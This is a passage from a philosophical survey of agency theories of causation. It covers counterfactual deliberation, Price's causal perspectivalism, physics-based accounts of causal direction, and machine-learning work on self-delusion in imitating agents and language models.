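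Fernandes's answer creates a problem for an agency theorist. She accepts that Maurice's survival still depends *causally* on what Tim does, though Tim has no effective means of ending Maurice's life. So in Tim's case, an outcome can depend causally on his acts without his having an effective means of changing it. She replies that causation matters mainly to people who are deliberating, and that Tim can't reasonably deliberate about an outcome he is already certain of. That explains why causal knowledge is no use to him, but not why the dependence should still count as causal.

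The methods also seem to differ in Gallow's story of the sticker, which involves no time travel. Suppose that whatever the woman decides, her evidence settles that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. If she holds this fixed, she should conclude that she would have the toy if she put the sticker on her own gift. On Lewis's method, the gifts' contents stay the same wherever she puts the sticker. Anyone who shares Gallow's view of the case will prefer Lewis's answer.

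### DeRose's indicatives

DeRose (2010) argued that people deliberate with indicatives after all, as long as the grounds for them don't involve backtracking. He also denied that "if I were to do A" introduces a genuine counterfactual about the future. He pointed out that the two statements about Oswald can both be true, but it sounds contradictory to say, "If I put Eve into this situation, she will sin; but if I were to put her into it, she wouldn't." In his view, "were to" signals that the act may well not happen and that the speaker isn't backtracking. In a reply to a critic, DeRose (2012) said that "if I do A" and "if I were to do A" do differ in literal content in ways that matter to deliberation.

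His main evidence comes from Gibbard's story about a gambler. In a version from *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020), Pete and Gus each draw a card from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3, and Pete may play or quit. If he plays, the higher card wins. Pete has the 1 and Gus has the 2. Zack has seen only Gus's card, but he knows that Pete would never play with a losing card, so he writes, "If Pete plays, he will win." A second onlooker has seen both cards and writes, "If Pete plays, he will lose." Both onlookers have good grounds, but only the second note would be useful to Pete. According to DeRose, Zack backtracked by reasoning from Pete's playing to Pete's having the 3.

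*DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* gives a better explanation. Zack's note is reliable only if Pete decides by looking at his card. If Pete decided by reading the note, he would no longer be following the policy that justified the note. Price made the same point about correlations that fail when somebody tries to exploit them, so an agency theorist can explain Pete's case without mentioning the direction of time.

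Krzyżanowska also denies that backtracking makes a conditional useless. "If Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law" is good advice, but the adviser has to reason from the job back to what would lead to it. DeRose could answer that this is reasoning from a goal to a means, and that he objected only to reasoning from an act to its causes. Another of her examples is "If you get a golden retriever, it will be a friendly dog." Buying the dog doesn't make it friendly, but it gives the buyer a friendly dog, so even this advice concerns an effective means of getting one.

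A case of Andy Egan's is more troublesome. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. If he keeps his present opinion of himself fixed, he should think that pressing would probably leave him alive and better off. But Egan thinks he shouldn't press, because if he does, he is probably a psychopath and will die. That reasoning backtracks, and many people find it sensible.

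Bonanno argues that Paul should ignore it. Suppose a friend tells him that in a large study every psychopath was sure he wasn't one, while only a fraction *q* of the other subjects were sure. If a proportion *p* of people are psychopaths, Paul's confidence in his own sanity should lead him to put the chance that he is one at

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 0.1 and q at 0.2, this is about 0.36, which may be enough to stop Paul from pressing the button. The friend then adds that every psychopath in the study pressed a fake button. Paul's new plan not to press now seems to prove that he isn't a psychopath, so he should press. Bonanno concludes that a theory of deliberation should not let people treat their own beliefs or acts as evidence.

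The circle is less damaging than it looks. The psychopaths in the study pressed because they were sure of themselves, and none of them knew about the study. Paul is holding back because he knows about it, so the finding about who pressed doesn't apply to him. His restraint therefore proves nothing about his character, and he can stop reasoning at the second step.

Bonanno agrees with DeRose about indicatives. He thinks that "if I take", "if I were to take" and "if I had taken" can all express the same belief, held before choosing, between choosing and acting, and afterwards. But his model also requires the chooser to have the same credences about her circumstances whichever act she considers. Under this rule, Sophie's credence that she has the condition is 0.1 whichever career she considers. The grammar of the conditional hardly matters, because the rule serves the same purpose as Lewis's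 small miracle.

### Whose counterfactuals?

Torre argued in 2025 that deliberators use future-directed counterfactuals, and that the dependence these express explains why the future is open. The dispute with DeRose over which conditionals deliberators use makes little practical difference to Sophie, who gets 0.1 from either kind once she stops backtracking. Torre's explanation of openness has some appeal, since where Sophie lives next year depends on her decision and where she grew up doesn't. But dependence, like Ismael's interference, accounts only for the part of the future that people can affect. And if the past is independent of Sophie's choice only because she holds it fixed when she evaluates counterfactuals, its independence can't explain why she should regard it as fixed.

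An agency theorist would say that counterfactuals normally hold the past fixed because people need them to when deciding what to do. The story of Jim and Jack gives this some support. Speakers can read the same sentence with or without backtracking, and their needs when deciding are a plausible explanation of why they usually don't backtrack. However, explaining why people prefer a reading doesn't explain what makes a statement true on that reading. If Albert is right, a law of physics does much to determine which counterfactuals are true, and would do so even if nobody ever deliberated.

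Fernandes gives the agent a larger role, because what Tim has in his pocket affects which counterfactuals are true relative to him. She thinks the right method varies with the context, and that an onlooker may sometimes let Maurice's future vary. But her rule covers only decisions and the acts that follow from them. For other cases she suggests finding a point where somebody could have decided differently, which is easy for a war but hard for an earthquake.

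Even for decisions, her rule depends on what evidence a person has, not on whether that person is the one choosing. A friend who had seen the photograph would also tell Tim that he would miss. A careers adviser, who has no choice to make, can tell Sophie that her risk of dying young would be the same in the seminary as in the army. He can also believe that if she chooses the seminary, she will probably die young. He would use the first statement to help her decide, and the second if he were pricing her life insurance.

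## Would causes differ for different agents, or where no one can act?

Sophie and her careers adviser agree about what would happen if she joined the army, which is unsurprising because both remember the past and plan for the future. Price argued in *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005; final version 2007) that causal concepts, including the distinction between cause and effect, depend on an agent's viewpoint of this kind, as the distinction between here and there depends on a speaker's location. If he is right, agents with a different viewpoint might see some of our causes as effects, and vice versa, and creatures that couldn't act might have no use for the distinction between cause and effect.

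### Options and fixtures

Price starts by describing deliberation in a way meant to fit any agent, human or not. A deliberator divides matters of fact into options and fixtures. Her options are whatever she thinks she can make true. She has immediate control over her direct options, and she expects to achieve her indirect options by choosing suitably among the direct ones. Everything else is a fixture. For the woman in Berlin, having the jam doughnut is a direct option and having sugar on her fingers is an indirect one. Her childhood and the date of the next eclipse are fixtures.

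The fixtures include everything she knows while she deliberates and everything she could, in principle, find out before she chooses. Price includes the latter because nothing can be both an input to a decision and something the decision settles. Suppose the woman treated a Berlin childhood as an indirect option, which she could secure by choosing jam. She might learn from the old school registers, before she chose, that she grew up in Hamburg. She would then have to regard her childhood as both already known and up to her. To avoid this, she has to treat as fixed anything she could look up, even if she never does. This supplies a step missing from Ismael's argument about records, because it gives the woman a reason to keep her credence at 0.5 without having seen the registers.

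An act moves something from the options to the fixtures. Before the woman chooses, it is up to her whether she has the jam doughnut. Once she has taken it, she knows that she has it and can no longer decide whether to take it, so she can treat it as given in her next decision, such as whether to fetch a napkin. Price thinks that, from the agent's point of view, intervening is just fixing something that wasn't already fixed. An intervention's effects are the indirect options that come with it.

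Price adds that a person can't take herself to know something while she takes herself to be able to decide it. Hieronymi describes a woman who knows that she will adopt a child and is still deciding whether to, which seems to be a counterexample. But the template requires only the point about inputs, not this stronger claim, and the woman doesn't use her friend's forecast as an input when she weighs the reasons for adopting.

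A harder problem is how to understand "in principle". In the version of Newcomb's problem with a seer, somebody could look into the opaque box and tell the chooser what it contains. If this makes the contents knowable in principle, they are fixtures and she should take both boxes, which isn't what Price recommends. If the contents count as knowable only when she could discover them without changing the set-up, the million dollars may be an indirect option. So the more broadly one reads "in principle", the less influence over the past the template allows.

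### Agents who face the other way

The template doesn't mention dates. When Price talks about what a deliberator could know before she chooses, he means earlier in the order in which she experiences events. For people, this order matches the direction in which entropy increases around them. Price imagines agents in a region of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction in time.

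Suppose one of these agents drops an ice cube into a glass of water at two o'clock by a human clock. She remembers the ice being in her freezer at three, and she will find the water cold at one. Her fixtures include what happened at three, and her indirect options include the water's temperature at one. She says that dropping the ice made the water cold.

If a human could film this and play it in the human order, he would see a glass of cold water at one o'clock. An ice cube would grow in the water and, at two, leap up into the agent's hand. If he held that causes come before their effects, he would say that the water's state at one helped produce the cube at two. He and the agent would agree on the correlation between the two events and disagree only about which was the cause.

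"Disagree" may be the wrong word, though. Price compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by the word, but each side applies it to the other, and neither is mistaken. Foreigners are still, as Price wrote, "as real as we are". They don't vanish when nobody is watching them, people can have false beliefs about them, and a geographer could study where they live. But someone who has travelled and heard the locals call her a foreigner has learned that being foreign is less objective than she thought. Price thinks that reversed agents would teach people the same lesson about causes.

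The comparison also covers creatures that lack the relevant viewpoint. If people stopped dividing themselves into tribes or nations, their descendants would have nobody to call foreign, because the rule for using the word requires the speaker to belong to a group. People across the border, by contrast, apply it to a different group. Similarly, Price thinks that reversed agents would have the concept of a cause and apply it the other way round, whereas a creature that wasn't an agent would lack what it takes to use the concept. Dummett's intelligent trees, for instance, have fixtures and no options. Price goes further than Dummett, who was inclined to allow the trees a thin notion of cause.

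Because many people find reversed agents too much like science fiction, Price also offers an everyday case. A patient dies because nobody gave him antibiotics. It may be true that he would have lived if a stranger in a distant city had travelled to his bedside with some, but nobody says that the stranger caused his death by staying at home. Woodward's explanation is that speakers don't regard the visit as a serious possibility, and he accepts that this makes causal judgements slightly subjective. In Price's terms, speakers treat the behaviour of distant strangers as a fixture. Someone with different interests might treat it as an option and reach a different causal judgement.

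This example supports a weaker conclusion than the ice example does. Two people who disagree about the stranger can still agree on everything that would have happened if he had come. They disagree only about which of the many conditions for the patient's death should be called causes, and neither would say that the death caused the stranger to stay at home. The claim that causal *direction* depends on viewpoint still rests on the example of the reversed agents.

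### Craters before there were people

A common objection to the agency theory is that it makes causation depend on human beings. If causes are means that an agent could use, it seems that nothing caused anything before there were agents, and that causes would have been different if agents had been different. But asteroids surely caused craters on the Moon long before any agents existed.

Menzies and Price replied in 1993 by returning to the comparison with colour. Sunsets were red before any animal could see them, and they would still have been red if human eyes had developed differently. People can say this because they apply their actual standards for "red" to times and situations in which nobody has those standards, and they can do the same with "cause". Human abilities help to explain why people have the concept of causation, but not why the Moon has craters.

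Woodward also suspected that agency theories encourage a "bizarre and magical way of thinking", in which people's ability to manipulate things creates the connections they exploit. That would take god-like powers. Price agrees that people have no such powers, but he makes a similar charge against Woodward. Woodward himself says the notion of a cause developed because there are situations in which *we* could change one thing by changing another. Agents with other sources of knowledge would judge differently what they could change. Price thinks anyone who takes the human judgements to be uniquely correct gives the human viewpoint a god-like status.

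Woodward also asks why animals would have evolved to distinguish causes from correlations if the world itself contains only correlations. Price answers that one could ask the same about "here" and "now". A complete map of a city doesn't help a lost walker until she knows where she is on it. No landscape has a feature called "here", but any creature that has to find its way needs the notion (a point he takes from the philosopher John Perry). So it isn't surprising if creatures that act have concepts suited to acting.

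This answers the charge that causal thinking would be pointless, but the reply about sunsets is less satisfying. On that reply, people speak truly when they say that asteroids caused craters before there were agents. But a reversed agent applying her own standards to the Moon could say just as truly, in her sense of "cause", that the craters came first and the impacts were their effects. Someone who raised the objection probably wanted to hear that something about the impacts themselves makes them the causes.

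In 1993 Menzies and Price thought that causal judgements varied less with the judge than colour judgements do. A giant who can push boulders and a child who can push only toy bricks will recognise the same possible causes, because each can reason by analogy from her own case. The only exception they saw was the case of Dummett's trees. Price now thinks they were mistaken, because a reversed agent differs from people in the direction of her powers and not just in their strength. He concludes that causation is more anthropocentric than he, Menzies or Woodward had realised.

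### Continents and wormholes

The movement of continental plates causes earthquakes, but nobody can move a continental plate. In 1993, Menzies and Price rejected the reply that an agent strong enough to move one could bring about an earthquake by doing so. They argued that trying to test a disposition can alter or hide it. For example, an agent big enough to grip a continent might shake the ground just by standing on it.

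Menzies and Price appealed to resemblance to account for causes that no one can control. When an agent can use one event as a means to another, certain intrinsic features of the situation make this possible, and they held that these features are not themselves causal. A seismologist can set off small tremors in a laboratory by sliding blocks past each other. If tectonic plates share the relevant features with the blocks, she can infer that the plates' movement causes earthquakes, even though she can't move them.

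Woodward replied that small models often look like the real thing but behave differently. If one block is ten times as long as another in every direction, it weighs 1,000 times as much but rests on 100 times the area, so the pressure under it is ten times as great. A process that hardly matters in the laboratory may therefore matter a great deal under a continent. To decide whether the blocks resemble the plates in the right respects, the seismologist has to judge whether the same causal processes are at work in both. The resemblance is therefore causal, so Menzies and Price can't use it to explain what causation is.

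Price answers that Woodward has the same problem. Woodward agrees that there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, so he also has to extend the idea of a cause to cases where no one can act. Whether he relies on similarities that aren't causal or on general principles, such as the principle that an experiment would give the same result elsewhere, Menzies and Price can do the same.

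The answer works better for Price's current position than for the 1993 definition. Woodward doesn't claim to explain causation in other terms, so he can say that the blocks and the plates resemble each other causally. Menzies and Price wanted a definition that avoided causal terms, so admitting this would be a serious problem for them. Price has since given up the definition, so he can now say whatever Woodward says about continents.

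He also argues that remote cases are *harder* for someone who believes that causation is fully objective. Suppose you ask whether it is dark now at some spot on a distant planet. The word "now" depends on the speaker, but you can extend it to the planet by saying that it is dark there now if the darkness there is simultaneous with your question. According to relativity, though, distant events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, so the question may have no answer until somebody chooses a frame. People had extended "now" to other planets on an assumption about physics that turned out to be not quite true.

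Price imagines that the same thing happens to "cause". A distant region of space and time is connected with ours only by two wormholes. If you send one of a pair of matched clocks through each wormhole, they come out running in opposite directions in time, and nothing makes either direction the right one. If you ask which events in that region you could use to bring about which others, the answer seems to depend on which wormhole you would go through. If you insist that causation there still has a direction, you have to admit that you can't tell what it is, and you may start to wonder how you know which way it runs in the next galaxy. Price would rather say that people extend their notion of cause to such places provisionally, and may have to correct it when they learn more physics.

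The argument works well against someone who thinks causal direction is a basic feature of the world, unconnected with anything else that physicists measure. But if a visitor to the region finds that ice melts and eggs break there in the direction the first clock runs, she might reasonably conclude that causes run that way too, whichever wormhole she came through.

### Does physics settle the direction?

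The basic laws of motion don't settle which events cause which. Fernandes illustrates this with 26 billiard balls on a frictionless table. Ball A hits ball B, which was at rest, and B rolls away. From the positions and velocities of all 26 balls at one time, we can use Newton's laws to calculate their positions and velocities at another, but this doesn't identify A's movement as the cause of B's. Even a ball that touched nothing matters to the calculation, since it could have been in the way. The calculation also works equally well from the later time to the earlier one.

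Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer look for the source of causal direction in statistical mechanics, the physics of entropy. Someone who takes this approach can accept that Price's reversed agents are possible but deny that they show causal direction depends on the agent. "Down" points in different directions in Norway and Australia, but Norwegians and Australians agree about which way things fall in each country, because the direction depends on the place and not on who is speaking. Causal direction might likewise depend on which way entropy increases in a region, whoever is observing it.

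To tell the two views apart, suppose the reversed agent could watch the human region through a window. She would see something like the backwards world that Dummett imagined for his trees, and she could explain events there by what came after them, as he thought the trees should. She could then conclude that causes there run the opposite way to causes at home, and she would agree that the asteroids caused the craters. Price could answer that she has discovered only a direction of explanation, which becomes a direction of *causation* when someone can use it to get things done. But it would be natural for her to use the word "cause" as the physicist suggests. This counts against the comparison with "foreigner", because a traveller who learns all about the people across the border does not start calling her own people foreign.

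Ismael (2015), in *How Do Causes Depend on Us*, distinguishes several ways concepts can depend on their users and offers a refined version of Price's thesis that she thinks is truer to his arguments. In a later paper on quantum theory, the philosopher Peter Evans reports her view that agents divide up the world according to what they can exploit, but the structure of possibilities they divide up is the same from every viewpoint.

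Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that perspective doesn't fully explain the direction of causation. When one ball hits another, the collision itself has no direction in time. It makes a difference to the second ball's later velocity if you hold the earlier velocity fixed, and to the earlier velocity if you hold the later one fixed. People describe it in the first way because they can remember the past and can't affect it. So far this is Price's view. But it doesn't explain why people can affect only the future, which is a fact about physical systems and not a way of looking at them. Rovelli thinks that only the growth of entropy from a low starting point can explain this.

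Rovelli supports this with a simple model in which the "agent" is a hot body that occasionally touches one of several cold ones. Heat flows into whichever body it touches, leaving that body warmer than the rest for a while. Selecting one of N possible outcomes in this way produces log₂ N bits of information, or 3 bits if there are eight cold bodies. Entropy must rise by more than this amount for the information to be produced. If all the bodies had the same temperature, no selection could take place. A hot body does not deliberate, but the model is meant to explain only why choices make a difference afterwards and not before. Rovelli notes that Loewer had recently reached a similar view independently.

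Price can accept all of this, since he too puts his reversed agents in a region where entropy increases the other way. The remaining dispute is whether agency explains anything more once physics has supplied the direction.

On Fernandes's account in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, one type of event causes another if and only if a decision to bring about the first for the sake of the second, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of the second. For example, Tamsin's taking her umbrella causes her to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it for the sake of staying dry would be adequate grounds for believing that she will. Price's theory is about why people have causal concepts, but Fernandes intends hers as a claim about causal relations themselves, one that any theory of what causation is must respect.

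Fernandes's main argument is that rival theories, such as Lewis's or one based on entropy, don't explain why anybody should care about causes. Woodward's doesn't either, because he defines control and causation in the same terms and so can't explain the importance of one by its connection with the other. Papineau says that his recent theory, which he designed to explain why statistical methods can uncover causes, does also explain the connection between causation and rational action. But Fernandes is right that a theory could get the direction of causation right in every case without explaining this connection.

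Fernandes's account favours Price less clearly than one might expect. The reversed agent's decision to drop the ice in order to get cold water would be excellent evidence of cold water at one o'clock. So by Fernandes's test the ice causes the cold water, and a physicist who follows the local growth of entropy will agree. The test would give conflicting results only if agents who faced opposite ways in time could act on the same events, perhaps because they entered the distant region by different wormholes. Fernandes would then have to make causal relations relative to an agent, as Price does, but it isn't clear that physics allows such a case. In all other cases, one can say that entropy determines the direction of causation and that deliberation explains why the direction is worth knowing.

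### A machine that learns what works

In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) try to show that a fairly simple machine could have the viewpoint agency theorists describe, though those theorists often write as though only people could have it. The machine has sensors, which the world acts on, and actuators, which act on the world. It stores records of both in memory, and a learning component finds connections between the records. Milburn and Shrapnel claim that causal relations are these learned connections.

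In Milburn and Shrapnel's first example, a machine fires particles towards a small hill. Particles with enough energy go over the hill and never return, and the rest roll back. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often, but it receives a reward whenever a particle comes back, and it gradually learns to fire mostly low-energy ones. An outside physicist who can't read the machine's records sees only a device that now sends less heat over the hill. Milburn and Shrapnel think she can describe it completely using thermodynamics, without mentioning causes. From the inside, though, the machine has learned that firing a low-energy particle is a way to get one back.

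In a second example, the machine has two switches and a sensor, and a particle reaches the sensor only if exactly one of the switches is on. There are four settings of the switches and two possible readings for each, which makes 16 rules that the machine has to choose between. Milburn and Shrapnel apply a standard result from learning theory. To be confident to degree 1 − δ that a rule which fits all the trials so far will be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, the machine needs at least

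(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

trials. If it wants to be 95% confident of an error rate below one in ten, this comes to 58.

The machine could learn nothing in a world at thermal equilibrium, where everything has the same temperature. A sensor normally rests in a low-energy state until something outside pushes it into a higher one, whereas an actuator rests in a high-energy state and gives up energy when it acts. Random jostling causes errors in both, and if the surroundings are too hot, the sensor's readings are unrelated to what the machine did. So the machine needs a supply of low-entropy energy to keep its parts working and to learn. Milburn and Shrapnel refer to the Past Hypothesis to explain why the universe contains such supplies.

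The model also gives some support to Price's story about reversed agents. Reversing the direction of time in the equations turns sensors into actuators and actuators into sensors. In the hill example, low-energy particles still go out and come back, so the machine learns the same connection as before. Milburn and Shrapnel speculate that no machine of this kind could work out from its own experience which way time runs in the universe as a whole, so a reversed agent would find her life ordinary.

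Milburn and Shrapnel say their account isn't anthropocentric, since the machine isn't human. It does show that the viewpoint needn't be human. But they call causal relations perspectival because every machine has its own records, which isn't what Price means by the word. Two machines with different records could still agree about what causes what, just as two doctors can agree about a drug after treating different patients. And if causal relations are connections between a machine's records, it is hard to see how there could be any inside the sun, where no machine will ever make records. This is the problem of the continents again, and Milburn and Shrapnel would need some principle for extending the idea of a cause beyond what their machine has tried.

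Milburn and Shrapnel point out another gap, which they thank Price for noticing. While the machine is learning about the switches, it can choose its settings at random. An onlooker can give each setting a probability, but nothing in the model represents the machine having a credence about what it will do, or deciding what to do. They conclude that it is "too simple to ground the concept of agential volition". The gap matters especially for the agency theory, because the machine's random choices have no common cause with the sensor readings, so it never has to set aside what a choice would reveal about what caused it. The woman in Berlin does have to set that evidence aside, and the model doesn't explain how she could.

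### Quantum measurement

Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, applies perspectivalism to the preferred-basis problem in quantum mechanics. A particle's spin can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as up and down. When the particle interacts with a measuring device, the two enter a joint state. A physicist can write this state as a combination of "up" and "down" results or, just as correctly, of "left" and "right" results. But an experimenter gets a definite result from only one of these pairs. The problem is to explain what selects that pair.

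Many physicists answer by appealing to decoherence. The device is always interacting with its environment, such as the air and light around it, and these interactions quickly make some of its possible states stable and suppress the interference between them. Evans objects that this assumes a division of the world into a particle, a device and an environment, and that quantum mechanics doesn't determine how to make that division. He thinks the division comes from how agents are built, because their senses and instruments respond to some quantities but not others.

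Evans models his account of quantum measurement on causation. To discover that one variable causes another, an agent must first describe the world in terms of variables, at a level of detail that suits what she can do. Then, as Price argued, her orientation in time determines which variable is the cause. Evans thinks that measurement depends on the agent in a similar way. Agents with similar bodies and tools, working at a similar scale, will divide up the world alike and agree about the results. Humans form one such group, and Evans says that whether artificial systems or extraterrestrials belong to it depends on how far they share our constraints. Quantum mechanics would then be a theory of how the world responds to agents like us.

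A physicist might reply that evolution explains why human senses match stable states, since creatures need information that lasts long enough to use. Evans says this reply again assumes that somebody has already separated the system from its environment. But his own account may assume this too, because an agent with a body and instruments is already marked off from the rest of the world. Price escaped a similar circle by no longer trying to say what causation is, but Evans can't do this so easily if facts about bodies and instruments are supposed to settle what counts as a measurement. He admits that he has rearranged the measurement problem rather than solved it, because he still has to say which interactions involve an agent.

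## What should a learning machine infer from its own actions?

Milburn and Shrapnel's machine could set its switches at random, so its choices gave it no evidence that it had to disregard. Many machines learn by copying people instead, and people usually act on information. A driver who brakes has often seen something in the road, so her braking is evidence of an obstacle. A machine that copies her may brake by chance. If it then treats its own braking as evidence of an obstacle, it will infer one that nobody has seen.

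### The expert and the imitator

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in the left or right box. An expert who gets a tip picks the correct box 90% of the time, and a machine learns this from records of many games. In the next game, the machine plays in the expert's place, without a tip. The expert picks each box half the time overall, so the machine imitates the expert by picking at random, and it happens to pick left.

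If the machine conditions on this pick as though the expert had made it, its credence that the prize is on the left becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The machine would have been just as confident in the other box if it had picked that one. If it treats its pick as an intervention, which the do-operator represents, its credence stays at 0.5. This is correct because a random pick is unrelated to where the prize is.

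In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the mistake a self-delusion. In their version of the game, the expert is always right and the other box contains a frog, so whichever box the machine picks, it becomes certain of winning.

Opening the box would correct the machine immediately, but the delusion does more harm when evidence arrives gradually. Suppose the machine can only shake the box it has picked. The box with the prize rattles 75% of the time and the other one 25% of the time. The machine shakes the left box and hears nothing.

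| Credence that the prize is on the left | Pick counted as evidence | Pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pick | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After picking left | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After hearing no rattle | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The silence is evidence against the left box by three to one, but the deluded machine has already treated its own pick as evidence for that box by nine to one. If it keeps imitating the expert, it will pick left again with probability 0.7 and treat that pick as evidence too. A machine that treated its pick as an intervention would pick left again with probability only 0.3.

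### Which term to leave out

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, give a general rule for avoiding this mistake, called the Bayesian control rule. They imagine a designer who has a good controller for each of several environments but doesn't know which environment the machine will face. Let m be the environment (in the game, the location of the prize), and let aₜ and oₜ be the machine's action and observation at step t. The machine's credence in m is proportional to one of these products:

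| Actions counted as evidence | Actions treated as interventions |
|---|---|
| P(m) × the product over t of P(aₜ given m and the past) × P(oₜ given m, the past and aₜ) | P(m) × the product over t of P(oₜ given m, the past and aₜ) |

The control rule uses the product on the right, which leaves out how likely the machine's own actions were in each environment. To choose its next action, the machine draws an environment at random according to its current credences and takes the action that the controller for that environment would take.

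The actions still matter to the calculation, because what can be inferred from a silent box depends on which box the machine shook. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) illustrates this with a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to simulate the next data point. She wouldn't add the simulated number to her data, because it only reflects what she already believes. But if the next output from the source of the data depends on her number, she needs the number to interpret that output, even though the number itself is not evidence. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) explains that the aim is to predict observations as effects of actions, without also predicting the actions.

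Ortega and Braun prove that under mild assumptions a machine that follows the rule comes to act like the right controller. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert whom the program imitates pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the program counted its own pulls as evidence, in one 20-round run it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won five times. In another run it mostly pulled a different bad arm, and in a third it found the best one. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

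Six runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. When the program counts a pull as evidence, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the arm then gives no reward, the odds fall by a factor of three, so even a losing pull doubles them overall.

### Training without a term to drop

A designer with an explicit model of the game can leave out one factor, but this isn't possible with a language model. Language models are sequence models, which learn from recorded sequences to predict the next item, and the records don't label the hidden facts that the writers knew. Somebody who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. If a model produces this sentence by chance and then treats it as if a person had written it, it will continue as though there were cheeseburgers. Ortega and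 colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant returns to cheeseburgers even after the customer has corrected it twice.

One proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. In the two-box game, the machine picks a box, and an expert who knows where the prize is then reveals which box they would have picked. The training adjusts the machine's probabilities towards the expert's answer, regardless of whether the machine picked the right box. Over many games, the machine picks left as often when the prize is on the right as when it is on the left. Its own picks therefore don't help it predict the expert's next move, and it learns to ignore them. Ordinary prediction training is enough to teach the machine to predict its observations.

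The remedy requires an expert who can respond while the machine acts. If the machine picks left where the expert in a recorded game picked right, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert picked left doesn't help, because in that game the prize was probably on the left. More recordings don't help either, since they all contain informed experts. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021. They also point out that a model in a conversation would have to learn to treat the same word differently depending on who produced it. For a sequence of three yes-or-no symbols, this increases the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

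Giving a machine a goal can introduce the same error. Suppose a sequence model has learned from records of taxi journeys, and someone asks it for the route of a driver who crossed the city in ten minutes. Most drivers who did this had empty roads, so the model may choose a route that is quick only when the roads are empty. Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing a goal is also an action, so the choice can't be evidence about the traffic.

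They expect self-delusion to do little harm when a machine's observations reveal the hidden facts. If the menu is in the prompt, for example, it hardly matters what the model would infer from its own remark about cheeseburgers.

### What the rule shares with the agency theory

The agent probability of 0.18 for the woman in the town with the gene was also calculated by leaving out the probability of her own act. But Ortega and Braun took their notion of an intervention from Pearl, not from the philosophy of agency. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2015), Ortega reaches the same result through game theory, where a player can't base a move on an opponent's secret move. He compares the person who acts with the "subject" of Jacques Lacan's psychoanalysis, and mentions Menzies and Price only near the end, among philosophers whose views are compatible with his mathematics.

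The rule also presupposes the causal order that agency theorists want to explain. If a host waited for the machine's pick and then put the prize in that box, the pick would be excellent evidence of where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate the result of an intervention without knowing whether the pick or the placement of the prize came first.

One of Ortega's examples comes closer to the agency theory. A visitor from another planet doesn't know whether the weather controls barometers or barometers control the weather, and gives each hypothesis a credence of ½. Watching can't help her decide, because both hypotheses predict the same correlations. She then sets a barometer to a reading that usually goes with sunshine, and it rains. Rain was twice as likely on the hypothesis that the weather controls the barometer, so her credence in that hypothesis rises to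 ⅔. Dummett's trees couldn't run this test, because they can observe but not act. But the visitor understands both causal hypotheses before she touches the barometer, so the example doesn't show that she got the idea of a cause from acting.

The two-box game doesn't refute evidential decision theory either. An evidentialist can say that the machine has left out part of its evidence. It knows that a machine without a tip picked left, and the 90% figure describes only people who had a tip. Given this fuller evidence, ordinary conditioning also leaves its credence at 0.5. Price defended Coco's chocolate in the same way, arguing that the doctors' figures didn't cover people with Coco's motive. Ortega considers adding a variable for whether the chooser knows the hidden fact. He objects that the chooser might not know its value and would then need another variable for that, and so on. This is a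 fair worry in general, but the imitating machine can record that nobody gave it a tip.

The machine's case is also easier than the smoker's, because its pick really is unrelated to the prize. The smoker only supposes that her gene has no influence on her choice, and she may be wrong. After she has smoked for years, she should think it more likely that she has the gene. Ramsey allowed for this when he said that a person's volition could later be a sign of the past to that same person. Ortega's claim that a subject "can never learn from her own actions", only from their effects, is true of the machine but too strong as a general rule. If the prize contained a magnet that pulled on the machine's arm, the machine should treat its picks as evidence of where the prize was.

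### Tests on language models

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to their own earlier answers. They gave a version of Google's Gemma 3 a set of 2,000 questions, each asking it to choose between two latitudes for a city, and then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It could also contain advice, supposedly from another language model.

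Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed that answer and 32.5% of the time when it didn't. When the prompt showed the answer and gave no advice, Gemma never changed it. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no reasoning and Gemma could have worked it out again from the question.

In a separate test with very easy questions, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answers with wrong ones. Gemma changed 74.5% of these, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answers, so it wasn't simply copying the answer in the prompt. When the prompt hid the first answer, contrary advice reduced the model's confidence in that answer about two and a half times as much as it should have, so a general tendency to keep its answers doesn't fully explain the results either.

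This looks like the delusion in the two-box game, but it may have a different cause. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to a different model, showing Gemma that answer made little difference, and Gemma departed from it about a third of the time either way (33.2% and 31.3%). If Gemma had treated its own answer as coming from an informed expert, we would expect another model's answer to influence it too. Perhaps Gemma infers a hidden fact about the speaker rather than the city. People who have just given an answer tend to stand by it, so a model that predicts what the same speaker will say next should predict that answer again.

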